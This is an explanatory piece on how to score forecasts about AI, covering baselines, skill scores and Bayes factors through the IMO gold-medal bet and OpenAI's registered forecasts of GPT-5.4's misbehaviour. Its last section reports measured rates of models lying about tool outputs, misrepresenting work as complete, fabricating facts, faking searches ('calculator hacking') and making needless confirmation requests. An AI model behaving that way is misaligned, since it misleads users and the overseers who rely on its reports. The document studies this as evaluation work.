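Forecasts about fast-changing quantities leave more room for skill. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of them had some professional or academic experience in AI. Halfway through the survey period, OpenAI announced o3, which scored much higher than its predecessors on some of the benchmarks in the survey.

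Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, lists the starting scores, median forecasts and outcomes. Four of the benchmarks have percentage scores: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (tasks from cybersecurity competitions), OSWorld (ordinary tasks on a computer) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems). The last column below is the median forecast's skill against persistence, using the starting scores after o3.

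| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |

The median forecasts missed by 40.4 points in total, about 67% less than the 121 points for persistence, the baseline that assumes scores won't change. But few people who followed AI in late 2024 expected scores to stop rising. A forecaster who knew only that scores would rise a lot could have achieved most of this reduction in error.

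A trend forecast is harder to beat, and for OSWorld the survey's own materials contain enough data to calculate one. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, give a best score of 12.24% in April 2024 and 24.5% at the end of that year, a gain of about 1.5 points a month. Another twelve months at that pace would have brought the score to about 43%. This trend missed by 29.7 points and the median forecast by 12.6, so the forecasters still have a skill of 0.58. (The comparison is rough, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.)

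The survey also asked about the combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The starting figure was $4.7 billion, the median forecast $16 billion and the result $30.4 billion. Against persistence, the forecast's skill is 0.44. But the survey also gave respondents growth figures for two of the companies. OpenAI's revenue had grown from $1.3 billion to $3.6 billion in ten months, and Anthropic's was on course to grow from $0.1 billion to $1 billion in fifteen. At those growth rates, and with xAI still at $0.1 billion, the total would have been about $25 billion. Against that trend, the forecast's skill is about −1.6. Respondents who thought of themselves as expecting fast progress may not have noticed that they were predicting a sharp slowdown in revenue growth.

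Persistence was the strong baseline for public concern about AI. The share of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem had averaged about 0.45% since March 2024. The median forecast was 2%, and the actual share was about 0.6%. The forecast's skill score was roughly −7.

Three yes-or-no questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models in a given area. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as a forecast of 50% on every question. But OpenAI had changed its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the weapons question unresolved. Without that question, the skill score against the 50%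 baseline would be 0.44, so the result depends almost entirely on how one question was settled.

#### Stale starting scores

A persistence forecast depends on the latest value, and people can disagree about what that was. When the survey opened, its materials gave 55% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified. The median forecast has a skill of about 0.73 against that figure but only about 0.23 against the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3. Using the older score therefore makes the same forecast look about three times as skilled.

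Neither figure is quite right. Binksmith and colleagues write that they didn't count o3's score because it was the best of five attempts and the survey allowed only one. They put the best eligible score at 62% by the end of December, which gives a skill of 0.62. But anyone who answered after hearing about o3 had good reason to expect eligible scores near 70% soon, and those scores reached that level by May. For those respondents, 0.23 is the more informative figure. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they made up 275 of the 413 forecasters it ranks.

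The starting score for Cybench was also out of date. The organisers gave 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45% for an earlier model, o1. With 45% as the starting score, the forecasters' skill on Cybench falls from 0.57 to 0.46.

A stale starting figure can also make the forecast itself less accurate, as Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, describes on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She predicted revenue of about $17 billion, apparently by multiplying the starting figure by the growth she expected. But that figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August, and the true total at the end of 2024 was probably about $6.4 billion. The same multiple would then have given about $24 billion, much closer to the result. Correcting the starting figure hardly changes the persistence baseline's score, because the $1.7 billion error is small compared with the growth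 in revenue.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the result of 40.7%, because the errors of two groups of forecasters happened to cancel. One group answered before o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and the other answered after. Epoch AI reports that the earlier group's median was around 30 points too low and the later group's around 10 points too high. Against a baseline of 24%, the later group's skill is about 0.4, compared with 0.96 for the combined median.

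#### Short and long timelines

The survey asked respondents when they expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People who expected this by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. If one group's predictions had been clearly more accurate, that would have been some evidence about which view of AI progress is right.

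On the benchmark questions, forecasters with short timelines had a mean score of −0.014 and those with longer timelines had a mean of 0.059, on a leaderboard where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.39). The median forecast did much better on these questions than persistence, the baseline that assumes no change, but this success is hardly evidence for either view of timelines because the two groups scored about the same.

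Epoch AI suggests that the two views may be hard to tell apart in this way because not everyone with long timelines expects slow progress on benchmarks. Some may expect fast progress but think benchmarks measure little of what human workers do. They could predict every score in the table correctly and still expect full automation to take decades.

### A hit rate with no baseline

The State of AI Report's record of 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses in 69 predictions resembles Finley's. A contrarian who answered each prediction with "that won't happen, at least not exactly as you say" would have been right 36 times to the report's 33, so the report's skill against this baseline is about −0.09. If each partial hit counts as half right for both sides, as in the report's second measure, the report wins by 57% to 43%. The winner therefore depends on how the 13 partial hits are counted, and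 the report itself decided which predictions were partial hits.

A forecaster who scores worse than someone who always says no may still have skill, as Finley did. Of his 100 tornado warnings, 28 came true, which was a good result because tornadoes occurred on fewer than 2% of occasions. The authors similarly write that most of their own predictions are of events with low base rates, and that predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing".

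But nobody wrote the base rates down. Finley also made 2,703 forecasts of "no tornado", so his critics could count the tornadoes he missed. The State of AI Report publishes about ten predictions a year of things that will happen and none of things that won't, so neither Gilbert's score nor Peirce's can be calculated for it.

A reader can fill part of the gap by writing down what a simple baseline would have predicted in each case. Three of the predictions made in 2024 show how this goes:

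- Competitors would fail to make a dent in Nvidia's market position. This was a hit, but a no-change forecaster would have said the same.
- An open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 did so, and a no-change forecaster would have been wrong.
- Investment in humanoid robots would trail off. It rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion, so the authors were wrong where both no change and the trend would have done better.

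The authors and the no-change forecaster each get two out of three right, so the authors' skill score is zero. Three predictions are far too few to judge the whole record by, but the second is clearly stronger evidence than the first, although both count as one hit.

### Choosing the baseline afterwards

A weakness of the OSWorld and revenue trends is that anyone calculating them now already knows the results. There is more than one reasonable way to extend a series, and the choice can determine whether the forecasters look good.

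OSWorld scores doubled between April and December 2024. If they had kept doubling every eight months, the best score at the end of 2025 would have been about 69%, 3 points from the result. The forecasters' skill against that baseline is −2.9, compared with 0.58 against a straight line. An S-shaped curve, which flattens as it nears 100%, gives about 54% and a skill of 0.34. For revenue, a straight line in dollars would have reached about $9 billion, and the forecasters' skill against it is 0.32, compared with −1.6 against a constant growth rate. A supporter of the forecasters could use the straight line both times, a critic could use the constant growth rate, and both could truthfully say they had used "the trend".

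Some baselines are easier to defend than others. People normally describe the growth of young companies in percentages, so a constant growth rate is the natural baseline for revenue. It is a poor baseline for a percentage score, because doubling every eight months for two years would have taken OSWorld to 196%. The doubling forecast came closest, but hardly anyone would have had a good reason to choose it in advance.

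Murphy's advice to use the strongest simple method also needs care when there is only one question to score. A meteorologist with thousands of forecasts can find out which simple method is generally the most accurate. On a single question, the most accurate method may just have been lucky, and using it as the baseline would make almost any forecaster look unskilled. The baseline should be the method with the best record on earlier, similar questions.

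It is safest to fix the baseline, its starting value, the method of extending it and the rule for judging the prediction before the outcome is known. If nobody did that, an assessor can still report the skill against each reasonable baseline. For OSWorld, leaving out the doubling forecast, the skill ranges from 0.34 to 0.74, so the forecasters beat every other baseline. For revenue, the range includes zero, so the survey doesn't show whether they had any skill there.

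### Pooling easy and hard questions

A forecaster can also seem skilled when a score averages over questions with very different base rates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where nobody can predict the weather. The best anyone can do is forecast from each island's usual range of temperatures, so every forecaster should have zero skill. But when they simulated 40,000 days of weather on each island and pooled the results, three standard measures showed positive skill, which increased with the difference between the two climates.

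A poorly chosen baseline can make a forecaster look more skilful than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of days are warm on one island and 10% on another. A forecaster who knows only these rates gives a 90% chance of a warm day every day on the first island and 10% on the second, for a Brier score of 0.09. Always forecasting the pooled base rate of 50% scores 0.25. Against that baseline, the forecaster appears to have a skill of 0.64 just from knowing how often each island is warm.

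A forecaster can beat a single base rate for a list of AI questions just by knowing which kinds of event are common. Suppose a list has ten questions like "Will the top score on this leaderboard rise this month?" and ten like "Will this company replace its chief executive this month?" Anyone who follows the news knows that the first kind usually comes true and the second kind usually doesn't. Against the base rate for the whole list, they would look skilled even if they had no idea which scores would rise or which executives would leave. Some topics may also be easier to predict than others. For predictions made up to 2024, with half credit for partial hits, the State of AI Report scored 75% on industry and 38% on each of geopolitics and investment. The industry predictions may just have been easier. The report concludes that its authors are better at predicting the technology and the companies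 building it than dealmakers and governments, but it made only four predictions on each of the two weaker topics.

Hamill and Juras recommend analysing each group separately, against its own base rate. If a single number is necessary, one can then average the groups' skill scores, weighting each by its number of forecasts. In their island example, this gives the correct score of zero.

Averaging skill scores across groups works well when each group contains many forecasts, but it can be very misleading when each has only one or two. Averaging the scores of the four benchmarks in the AI Digest survey gives 0.62, close to the 0.67 from adding up the errors. Including the question about public concern as a fifth group lowers the average to about −0.9, because persistence was almost exactly right on that question and the forecasters' skill score was −7. Adding up the errors instead gives 0.66,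 since an error of 1.4 percentage points hardly matters next to errors of 10 or 20. Neither number reflects that the forecasters did well on four questions and badly on one, so it is better to list the scores separately when there are so few questions.

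## Calculating likelihood ratios and Bayes factors

When two forecasters have each published a probability for the same event, a reader can calculate the likelihood ratio between them directly. One of the best-documented cases is a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students get nine hours over two days to solve six hard problems.

### The Olympiad bet

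Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky are AI researchers who have long disagreed about how suddenly powerful AI will arrive. In November 2021 they found that their forecasts differed on whether an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal at any International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2022 to 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put his probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16% or more. He later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%.

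In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the contest's coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models, whose answers three former medallists graded. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened.

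The likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08 = 2, so the medal is one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, which is 0.13 bits. Measured in bits, the medal is therefore about eight times as much evidence for Yudkowsky's forecast as the opposite outcome would have been for Christiano's, but Christiano thought that opposite outcome was 92% likely.

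Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit for a medal, and asked him to state a higher probability in advance if so. At 32%, for example, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits from the medal, but without it, Christiano would have gained 0.44 bits instead of 0.13.

The two probabilities also have to refer to the same event. Yudkowsky meant that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano meant that a system would be ready before the contest. On the page for Manifold's prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that he would have given about 10% to a version that let companies attempt the 2025 problems until December. With Yudkowsky's 16%, the ratio would then have been 1.6 and the evidence 0.7 bits. The medal satisfied both versions.

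### Other forecasts of the medal

Others also estimated the probability of an AI gold medal. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters in its 2022 tournament gave it 2.3% and the domain experts gave it 8.6%. One commenter on Christiano's post said 30%, and another reported betting the new Manifold market down from 58% to 40%.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Evidence relative to Christiano |
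|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | −1.8 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 0 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.1 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 1.0 bits |
| Commenter | 30% | 1.9 bits |
| Manifold, soon after opening | 40% | 2.3 bits |

The likelihood ratio of the domain experts' forecast to the superforecasters' is 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. Yudkowsky's forecast scores 2.8 bits better than the superforecasters' but 1.3 bits worse than the early market's, so the medal is slight evidence against him for anyone who shared the market's view in 2022.

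These comparisons are rougher than the one between Christiano and Yudkowsky. The tournament took place some months after Christiano's post, and its questions were worded differently. The early market price is also a poor guide to opinion, because a trader who thought it too high had to lock up money for years to profit from betting against it.

One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Christiano thought academics in AI would mostly be on his side, but he admitted he was uneasy about the bet because the commenter might be right. He would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view.

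### Crediting a number, a person or a theory

The one bit measures how strongly the medal favours a forecast of 16% over one of 8%. Christiano originally went further and wrote that anyone who had given the two men equal weight should now give Yudkowsky twice as much. A standard argument supports this. Suppose each starts with $1,000 and bets against the other by the Kelly rule, which sets stakes to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. They would trade at a price of 12%, halfway between their probabilities. After the medal, Yudkowsky would have $1,333 and Christiano $667. Without a medal, they would have had $955 and $1,045. In both cases, the ratio of their wealth changes by exactly the likelihood ratio.

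A commenter objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. The commenter would have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05 for a medal, and Christiano's by 1.005 for no medal. Christiano replied that people want to know whose model of AI is right, while the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's. He also said the result might overlap with other evidence about the two men. He moved the sentence about doubling to a footnote because he basically agreed that it was unreasonable as advice.

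Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the gap between 8% and 16% came from the two men's general views of AI, and a 90% chance that it was noise and both views implied 12%. The probability of the medal would then be 12.4% on Yudkowsky's view and 11.6% on Christiano's. The ratio between these probabilities would fall from 2 to 1.07, which is close to the commenter's figure.

The way Christiano's estimate changed suggests that much of it was noise. He first thought gold by 2025 was out of the question. He raised his estimate within a week after looking up old problems and medal thresholds, though he had seen no new progress in AI. He later wrote on the Manifold page that this mistake was "not really about AI forecasting". But he also wrote that progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so his view of AI also contributed to the mistake.

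Christiano also stated in advance how a medal would change his beliefs about larger questions. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI becomes vastly more capable over a short period, from 30% to perhaps 50%. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2, so he must have thought a medal twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. To be consistent with his overall 8% probability of a medal, those two probabilities have to be 12.8% and 6.4%. The same calculation for hard takeoff gives 13.3% and 5.7%, a likelihood ratio of 2.3. The absence of a medal should therefore have lowered his probability of transformative AI by 2040 only from 25% to 23.7%.

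He also listed things the result would provide little evidence about. It would reveal little about deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. It couldn't test the habit of extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate, or whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been working on theorem proving. The two men had tried and failed to find a question that tested any of these. After the medal was won, one reader of the post remarked that they had lost track of which models of AI had produced the disagreement.

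Neither probability specified how an AI would win. Christiano's main worry had been that a fairly traditional theorem prover would take gold in a year when four solved problems were enough. He thought this approach would succeed in 10 to 20% of years. Instead, general language models won by writing ordinary proofs. To count the medal as evidence for a theory of language models, someone would need to have stated beforehand a probability for a medal won in that way.

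In a second forecast, Christiano gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of the contests. No AI did this in 2024 or 2025 under his rule for choosing the problem, but Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that in 2026 a Chinese company's model solved all six problems.

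### Predicting the medal in 2022 and in 2025

The superforecasters gave the medal a probability of 2.3% in 2022, so a forecaster who was certain of it then would have earned a likelihood ratio of 1/0.023, or 43, relative to them. By early July 2025 the Manifold price was about 40%, and a forecaster who was certain of the same medal could earn a ratio of at most 2.5 relative to the market. By then a Google system had solved four problems at the 2024 Olympiad, and language models had begun to solve similar problems.

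People also learned less about AI from the medal in 2025 than they would have in 2022. A few weeks before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) gave AlphaProof, Google's specialised system for formal proofs, a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results. The article warned that people might learn nothing from such a medal, since AlphaProof could earn it by grinding through problems that needed no creativity. It put the chance of AlphaProof showing impressive creativity at only 5%.

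In August, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by the coach of the US team to compare the problems with those earlier systems had solved. The five problems that the winning models solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad, and in May Google had announced that Gemini had solved one rated 30 in the American national contest. Even a publicly available Gemini model could sometimes solve the problem rated 25 when given several attempts and a procedure for choosing the best. The sixth problem was rated 50, and no AI even got the right answer.

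So the contest had no problems in the range where a new ability would have shown. Suppose one theory was that language models had acquired a major new mathematical ability by July 2025, and another was that they had merely become more reliable. To use invented figures, the first might have implied a 90% chance of solving exactly the first five of these six problems, and the second a 70% chance. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3. Epoch AI did think the medal was evidence of greater reliability, because the models could submit only one proof per problem and all five proofs had no logical gaps.

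One of Epoch AI's forecasts shows how problem difficulty can distort a likelihood ratio. Epoch AI had given a 5% chance that a language model would either find a creative solution at the 2025 IMO or solve problem 3 or 6, which are normally the hardest. Language models then solved problem 3. A rival who had given this 50% (an invented figure) would appear to be favoured by a factor of 10. But problem 3 was unusually easy that year, and a commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* put the chance of such an easy one at 8%. Much of the surprise therefore came from the choice of problems, so a fair comparison of two theories of AI would use the probabilities each would have given after seeing how hard the problems were.

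Others in the thread argued about whether the medal should have changed anyone's mind. One wrote that it was obviously going to happen, while another pointed to the market price of 40%. They were partly answering different questions, since a person can be fairly sure that current methods will reach a given standard but unsure whether they will by July.

### Forecasts of a number

Many forecasts about AI models predict a score rather than an event. The calculation is the same, except that each theory spreads its probability over a range of scores. Suppose a model scored 40 on a benchmark, and two theories predict the next model's score. The narrow theory spreads its probability evenly from 55 to 65, and the wide theory spreads it evenly from 45 to 95. The next model scores 62. The narrow theory assigned 10% to each point and the wide theory assigned 2%, so the likelihood ratio is 5 in favour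 of the narrow theory, or 2.3 bits.

If the two sides had predicted only that the score would be higher than last time, both would have given that a probability of 100%, and the likelihood ratio would have been 1.

A narrow range also carries the risk of ruling out the actual result. If the score had been 70, the narrow theory would have given it zero probability. The likelihood ratio would then have been zero, and no later success could have raised the combined ratio above zero. A careful forecaster therefore leaves some probability outside the range. Suppose the narrow theory keeps 95% between 55 and 65 and spreads the other 5% evenly over the remaining 40 points of the wide range. The ratio for a score inside the narrow range falls slightly, to 4.75. For a score in the remaining 40 points, it is 1/16, or four bits in favour of the wide theory.

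### Averaging over parameters

Few theories of AI imply a fixed range. More often they have a parameter, such as the speed of progress, and each value implies a different range. The average that goes into the Bayes factor weights each value by how likely it seemed before the result:

P(result | theory) = Σ P(value | theory) × P(result | value, theory)

Suppose a flexible theory has five settings for the speed of progress, each with a 20% chance. The slowest implies a score between 45 and 55, the next a score between 55 and 65, and so on up to 95. The second setting gives a score of 62 a probability of 10%, the same as the narrow theory does. Supporters of the flexible theory can't count that full 10% after seeing a 62, because they had given the setting only a 20% chance beforehand. Averaged over all five settings, their theory gave 62 a probability of 0.2 × 10% = 2%, so the result favours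 the narrow theory by a factor of 5.

This penalty applies to the flexible theory only once. The result has ruled out the other four settings, so if the speed of progress stays the same, the flexible theory will give the same forecast as the narrow one for the next model, and the ratio between them for that model's result will be 1.

### Choosing the spread

The most common objection to Bayes factors is that they depend on how widely the analyst spreads a theory's probability. Suppose a model chooses between two tasks 200 times and picks the first one 115 times. One theory is that it has no preference, so each choice is like a coin flip. The rival theory is that it has a preference of unknown strength. The table gives the Bayes factor for the rival theory when its probability is spread evenly over different ranges for the rate at which the model chooses the first task.

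| Rates the rival theory allowed | Factor in its favour |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 6.3 |
| 40% to 60% | 3.2 |
| 0% to 100% | 0.84 |

If its supporters could choose the best-fitting rate, 57.5%, after seeing the data, the factor would be 9.6. A significance test at the usual 5% level would reject the coin-flip theory, but with the widest spread, the data slightly favour it.

The rows use the same data and differ only in how much probability the rival theory assigns to rates such as 5% or 95%, which perhaps hardly anyone thought plausible. If a flexible theory's probability is spread widely enough, the Bayes factor can favour the other theory whatever the data are, and some statisticians avoid Bayes factors for this reason.

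The usual reply is to report the Bayes factor for several reasonable spreads. Kass and Raftery (1995) argue in *Bayes Factors* that checking how sensitive the conclusion is to these choices is both important and feasible. If every reasonable spread gives a factor well above 1, the objection matters much less. In the example, some don't, so the analyst should report that the 200 choices favour a modest preference over none, but don't favour a preference that could have been of any size over none. The spread is also less open to dispute when a forecaster has published a range in advance, because it is then part of the forecast rather than a choice the analyst makes later.

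### Words for the numbers

The statistician Harold Jeffreys, who developed Bayes factors from 1935 onwards to compare the predictions of competing scientific theories, proposed verbal labels for them. *Approximate Bayes Factors and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Generalised Linear Models* (Raftery, 1996) uses a coarser version of these labels, usually called the Kass–Raftery scale.

| Jeffreys | Label | Kass–Raftery | Label |
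|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2 | Barely worth mentioning | 1 to 3 | Not worth more than a bare mention |
| 3.2 to 10 | Substantial | 3 to 20 | Positive |
| 10 to 32 | Strong | 20 to 150 | Strong |
| 32 to 100 | Very strong | Over 150 | Very strong |
| Over 100 | Decisive | | |

The medal favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by a factor of 2, which is barely worth mentioning on either scale. It favours the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of 3.7, which is "substantial" on one scale and "positive" on the other. Yudkowsky would have had to win five independent bets like this one, for a combined factor of 32, to reach "strong" on the Kass–Raftery scale.

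Raftery preferred the coarser scale because its labels are more stable. Over a range of reasonable spreads, the Bayes factor rarely crossed more than one boundary on that scale but often crossed two on Jeffreys's.

The labels are only conventions, and a theory that seemed very unlikely beforehand can still be more likely false than true after "strong" evidence in its favour. The labels also don't correct for selection. Someone who searches through a hundred old predictions will find a few with large Bayes factors by luck.

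### Log scores

The log score connects these calculations to the scoring of forecasts. A forecaster's log score on a question is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and the scores add up over questions. Subtracting one forecaster's total from another's gives the logarithm of the product of their likelihood ratios, which is the log Bayes factor between them:

Σ log P(outcome | A) − Σ log P(outcome | B) = log [P(all outcomes | A) ÷ P(all outcomes | B)]

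With base-2 logarithms, the difference is in bits. In the earlier invented example, the forecaster gave 60% to the two events that happened and 10% to the eight that didn't, while the base-rate forecast gave 20% to all ten. The forecaster's log scores add up to −2.7 and the base-rate forecast's to −7.2. The difference of 4.5 bits corresponds to a Bayes factor of 23 for the forecaster over the base-rate forecast.

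The same totals give a skill score of 1 − 2.7/7.2, or 0.63. If the forecaster did equally well on another ten events, the skill score would stay at 0.63, but the evidence would double to nine bits, a factor of over 500. Evidence grows with the number of questions, while the skill score is an average, so a modest score over hundreds of questions can be much stronger evidence than a high one over five.

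Unlike log scores, Brier scores have no exact link to Bayes factors, and the two can give very different results for extreme forecasts. If a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens, this adds at most one point to the Brier score for that question, but the log score is minus infinity because the forecaster claimed the outcome was impossible.

### Multiplying several ratios

Adding log scores, or multiplying likelihood ratios, is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier outcomes. For two outcomes, the rule is:

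P(A and B | theory) = P(A | theory) × P(B | A, theory)

The second factor is the probability the theory gives to B once A has happened. It equals the probability the theory gave to B at the start only if the theory treats the two outcomes as independent.

In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the Olympiad medal and to the results on three benchmarks, by factors of 3.7, 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. Multiplying these gives 65, or six bits, which is "strong" on the Kass–Raftery scale and "very strong" on Jeffreys's.

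But both groups gave all four probabilities in 2022, before they knew any of the results, and the four outcomes are closely related. A superforecaster who had learned that AI did far better than expected on the competition mathematics benchmark would surely have raised the probability of an Olympiad medal. Suppose both groups had thought a medal possible only if the other three results also occurred. The probability of all four results would then equal the probability of the medal, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the Bayes factor for all four would be 3.7.

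The right figure is probably between 3.7 and 65, but the published forecasts don't determine where, because nobody asked the groups how one result would change their forecast for the next. Forecasters who revise their probabilities after each result avoid this problem, since each new forecast already accounts for earlier outcomes.

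## OpenAI's registered forecasts of GPT-5.4's behaviour

In March 2026, OpenAI researchers registered forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, along with their scoring method and the baselines the forecasts had to beat. Readers can therefore estimate how much evidence the correct forecasts provide without guessing what anyone meant or expected.

### How the simulation works

The forecasts were based on the theory that a new model's replies to old conversations show how it will behave with new users. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, and used software to remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then checked the new replies for each kind of unwanted behaviour. It flagged about 25 in every 100,000 as hateful,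 and that rate became the forecast. After the release, GPT-5 Thinking flagged 39 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies to real users as hateful.

Eleven of the 20 behaviours are forms of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly kinds of deception, such as inventing the output of a tool or falsely claiming to have finished work. The team also made forecasts after the fact for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Altogether they used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files.

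The same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so a forecast that matches the outcome shows only that the grader's two counts agree. If the grader misses half of all deceptive replies, it will probably miss about half in both counts, and the forecast will still look accurate.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the outcomes on a logarithmic scale. But a persistence forecast, which repeats GPT-5.2's rates, does about as well. For GPT-5.4, the median error calculated from the published rates is about 1.5 for both methods, and the correlations are 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for persistence. Some of these behaviours are a hundred times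 as common as others, and these differences mostly persist from one model to the next, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate with the outcomes.

### Three versions of the result

The researchers registered two baselines, the persistence forecast and a forecast based on "challenging prompts", which are test conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already uses these tests when deciding whether to release a model. To turn the test scores into forecasts, the researchers fitted a curve relating earlier models' scores to how often those models misbehaved in real use. The tests cover only nine of the 20 behaviours.

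Williams and colleagues first filed their forecasts on 6 March. They say this was before the release, but Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, reported the launch on 5 March. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the team scored the forecasts on conversations from 12 to 26 March, which nobody could have seen at the time of filing. The filing also fixed the behaviours, the scoring period, the scoring rule and the statistical tests, so the team couldn't later choose the ones that made the forecasts look good. A correct March forecast should therefore be given full weight as evidence.

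On 20 April, more than three weeks after the scoring period ended, the team replaced the forecasts with new ones from a more realistic version of the simulation. They changed nothing else, and report that none of them looked at the outcomes until the next day. If so, the correct April forecasts can count as much as the correct March ones, because a likelihood ratio depends on what the forecasters knew, not on when they made the forecast. But readers have to trust the team's account, whereas the dates alone showed that the March forecasts came before the outcomes. By then OpenAI had also been running GPT-5.4 for six weeks, and the team could have picked up some impression of its behaviour.

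The April hits also support the improved simulation, not the one OpenAI had when it released the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated 5 March, contains an earlier set of forecasts for the 11 kinds of disallowed content. Compared with the card's own figures for GPT-5.2, they implied that eight of the 11 would become less common. In the later measurements, six of those eight had become more common. (The card and the paper give different rates for GPT-5.2, so this comparison is rough.)

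After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. A programming error had made the challenging-prompts baseline too weak. The filing also listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the persistence baseline look worse than it was. Correcting these mistakes strengthens the baselines and leaves OpenAI's forecasts unchanged, so the correct forecasts are weaker evidence for its method. Because the corrections go against OpenAI's own method, they deserve less suspicion than most corrections made after the outcomes are known.

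For each baseline, the table gives the number of behaviours on which the simulation had a better log score. The p-value is the probability of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if chance alone decided which method did better on each behaviour.

| Version | Better than persistence | p | Better than challenging prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
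| Amended 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The researchers' main registered prediction was that the simulation would beat persistence, and none of the three versions supports it. The simulation did beat challenging prompts in the April version. The final p-value is also below the usual 5% threshold, but Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as confirmation, because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

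### Where the simulation beat persistence

The average conceals some very good forecasts and some very bad ones. These are six of the 20, in replies per 100,000:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256 | 281 | 259 |
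| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the most impressive. The rate tripled, and the simulation came within 5% of the new rate. This correct forecast carries a lot of evidential weight because someone who expected GPT-5.4 to behave like GPT-5.2 would have thought such an increase very unlikely.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The true rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this error to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT system. They tested the explanation by having GPT-5.4 redo its own real conversations in the simulation. Most of the largest errors remained, so a change in what users asked can't have caused them. The team estimates that its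 largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had been perfectly realistic.

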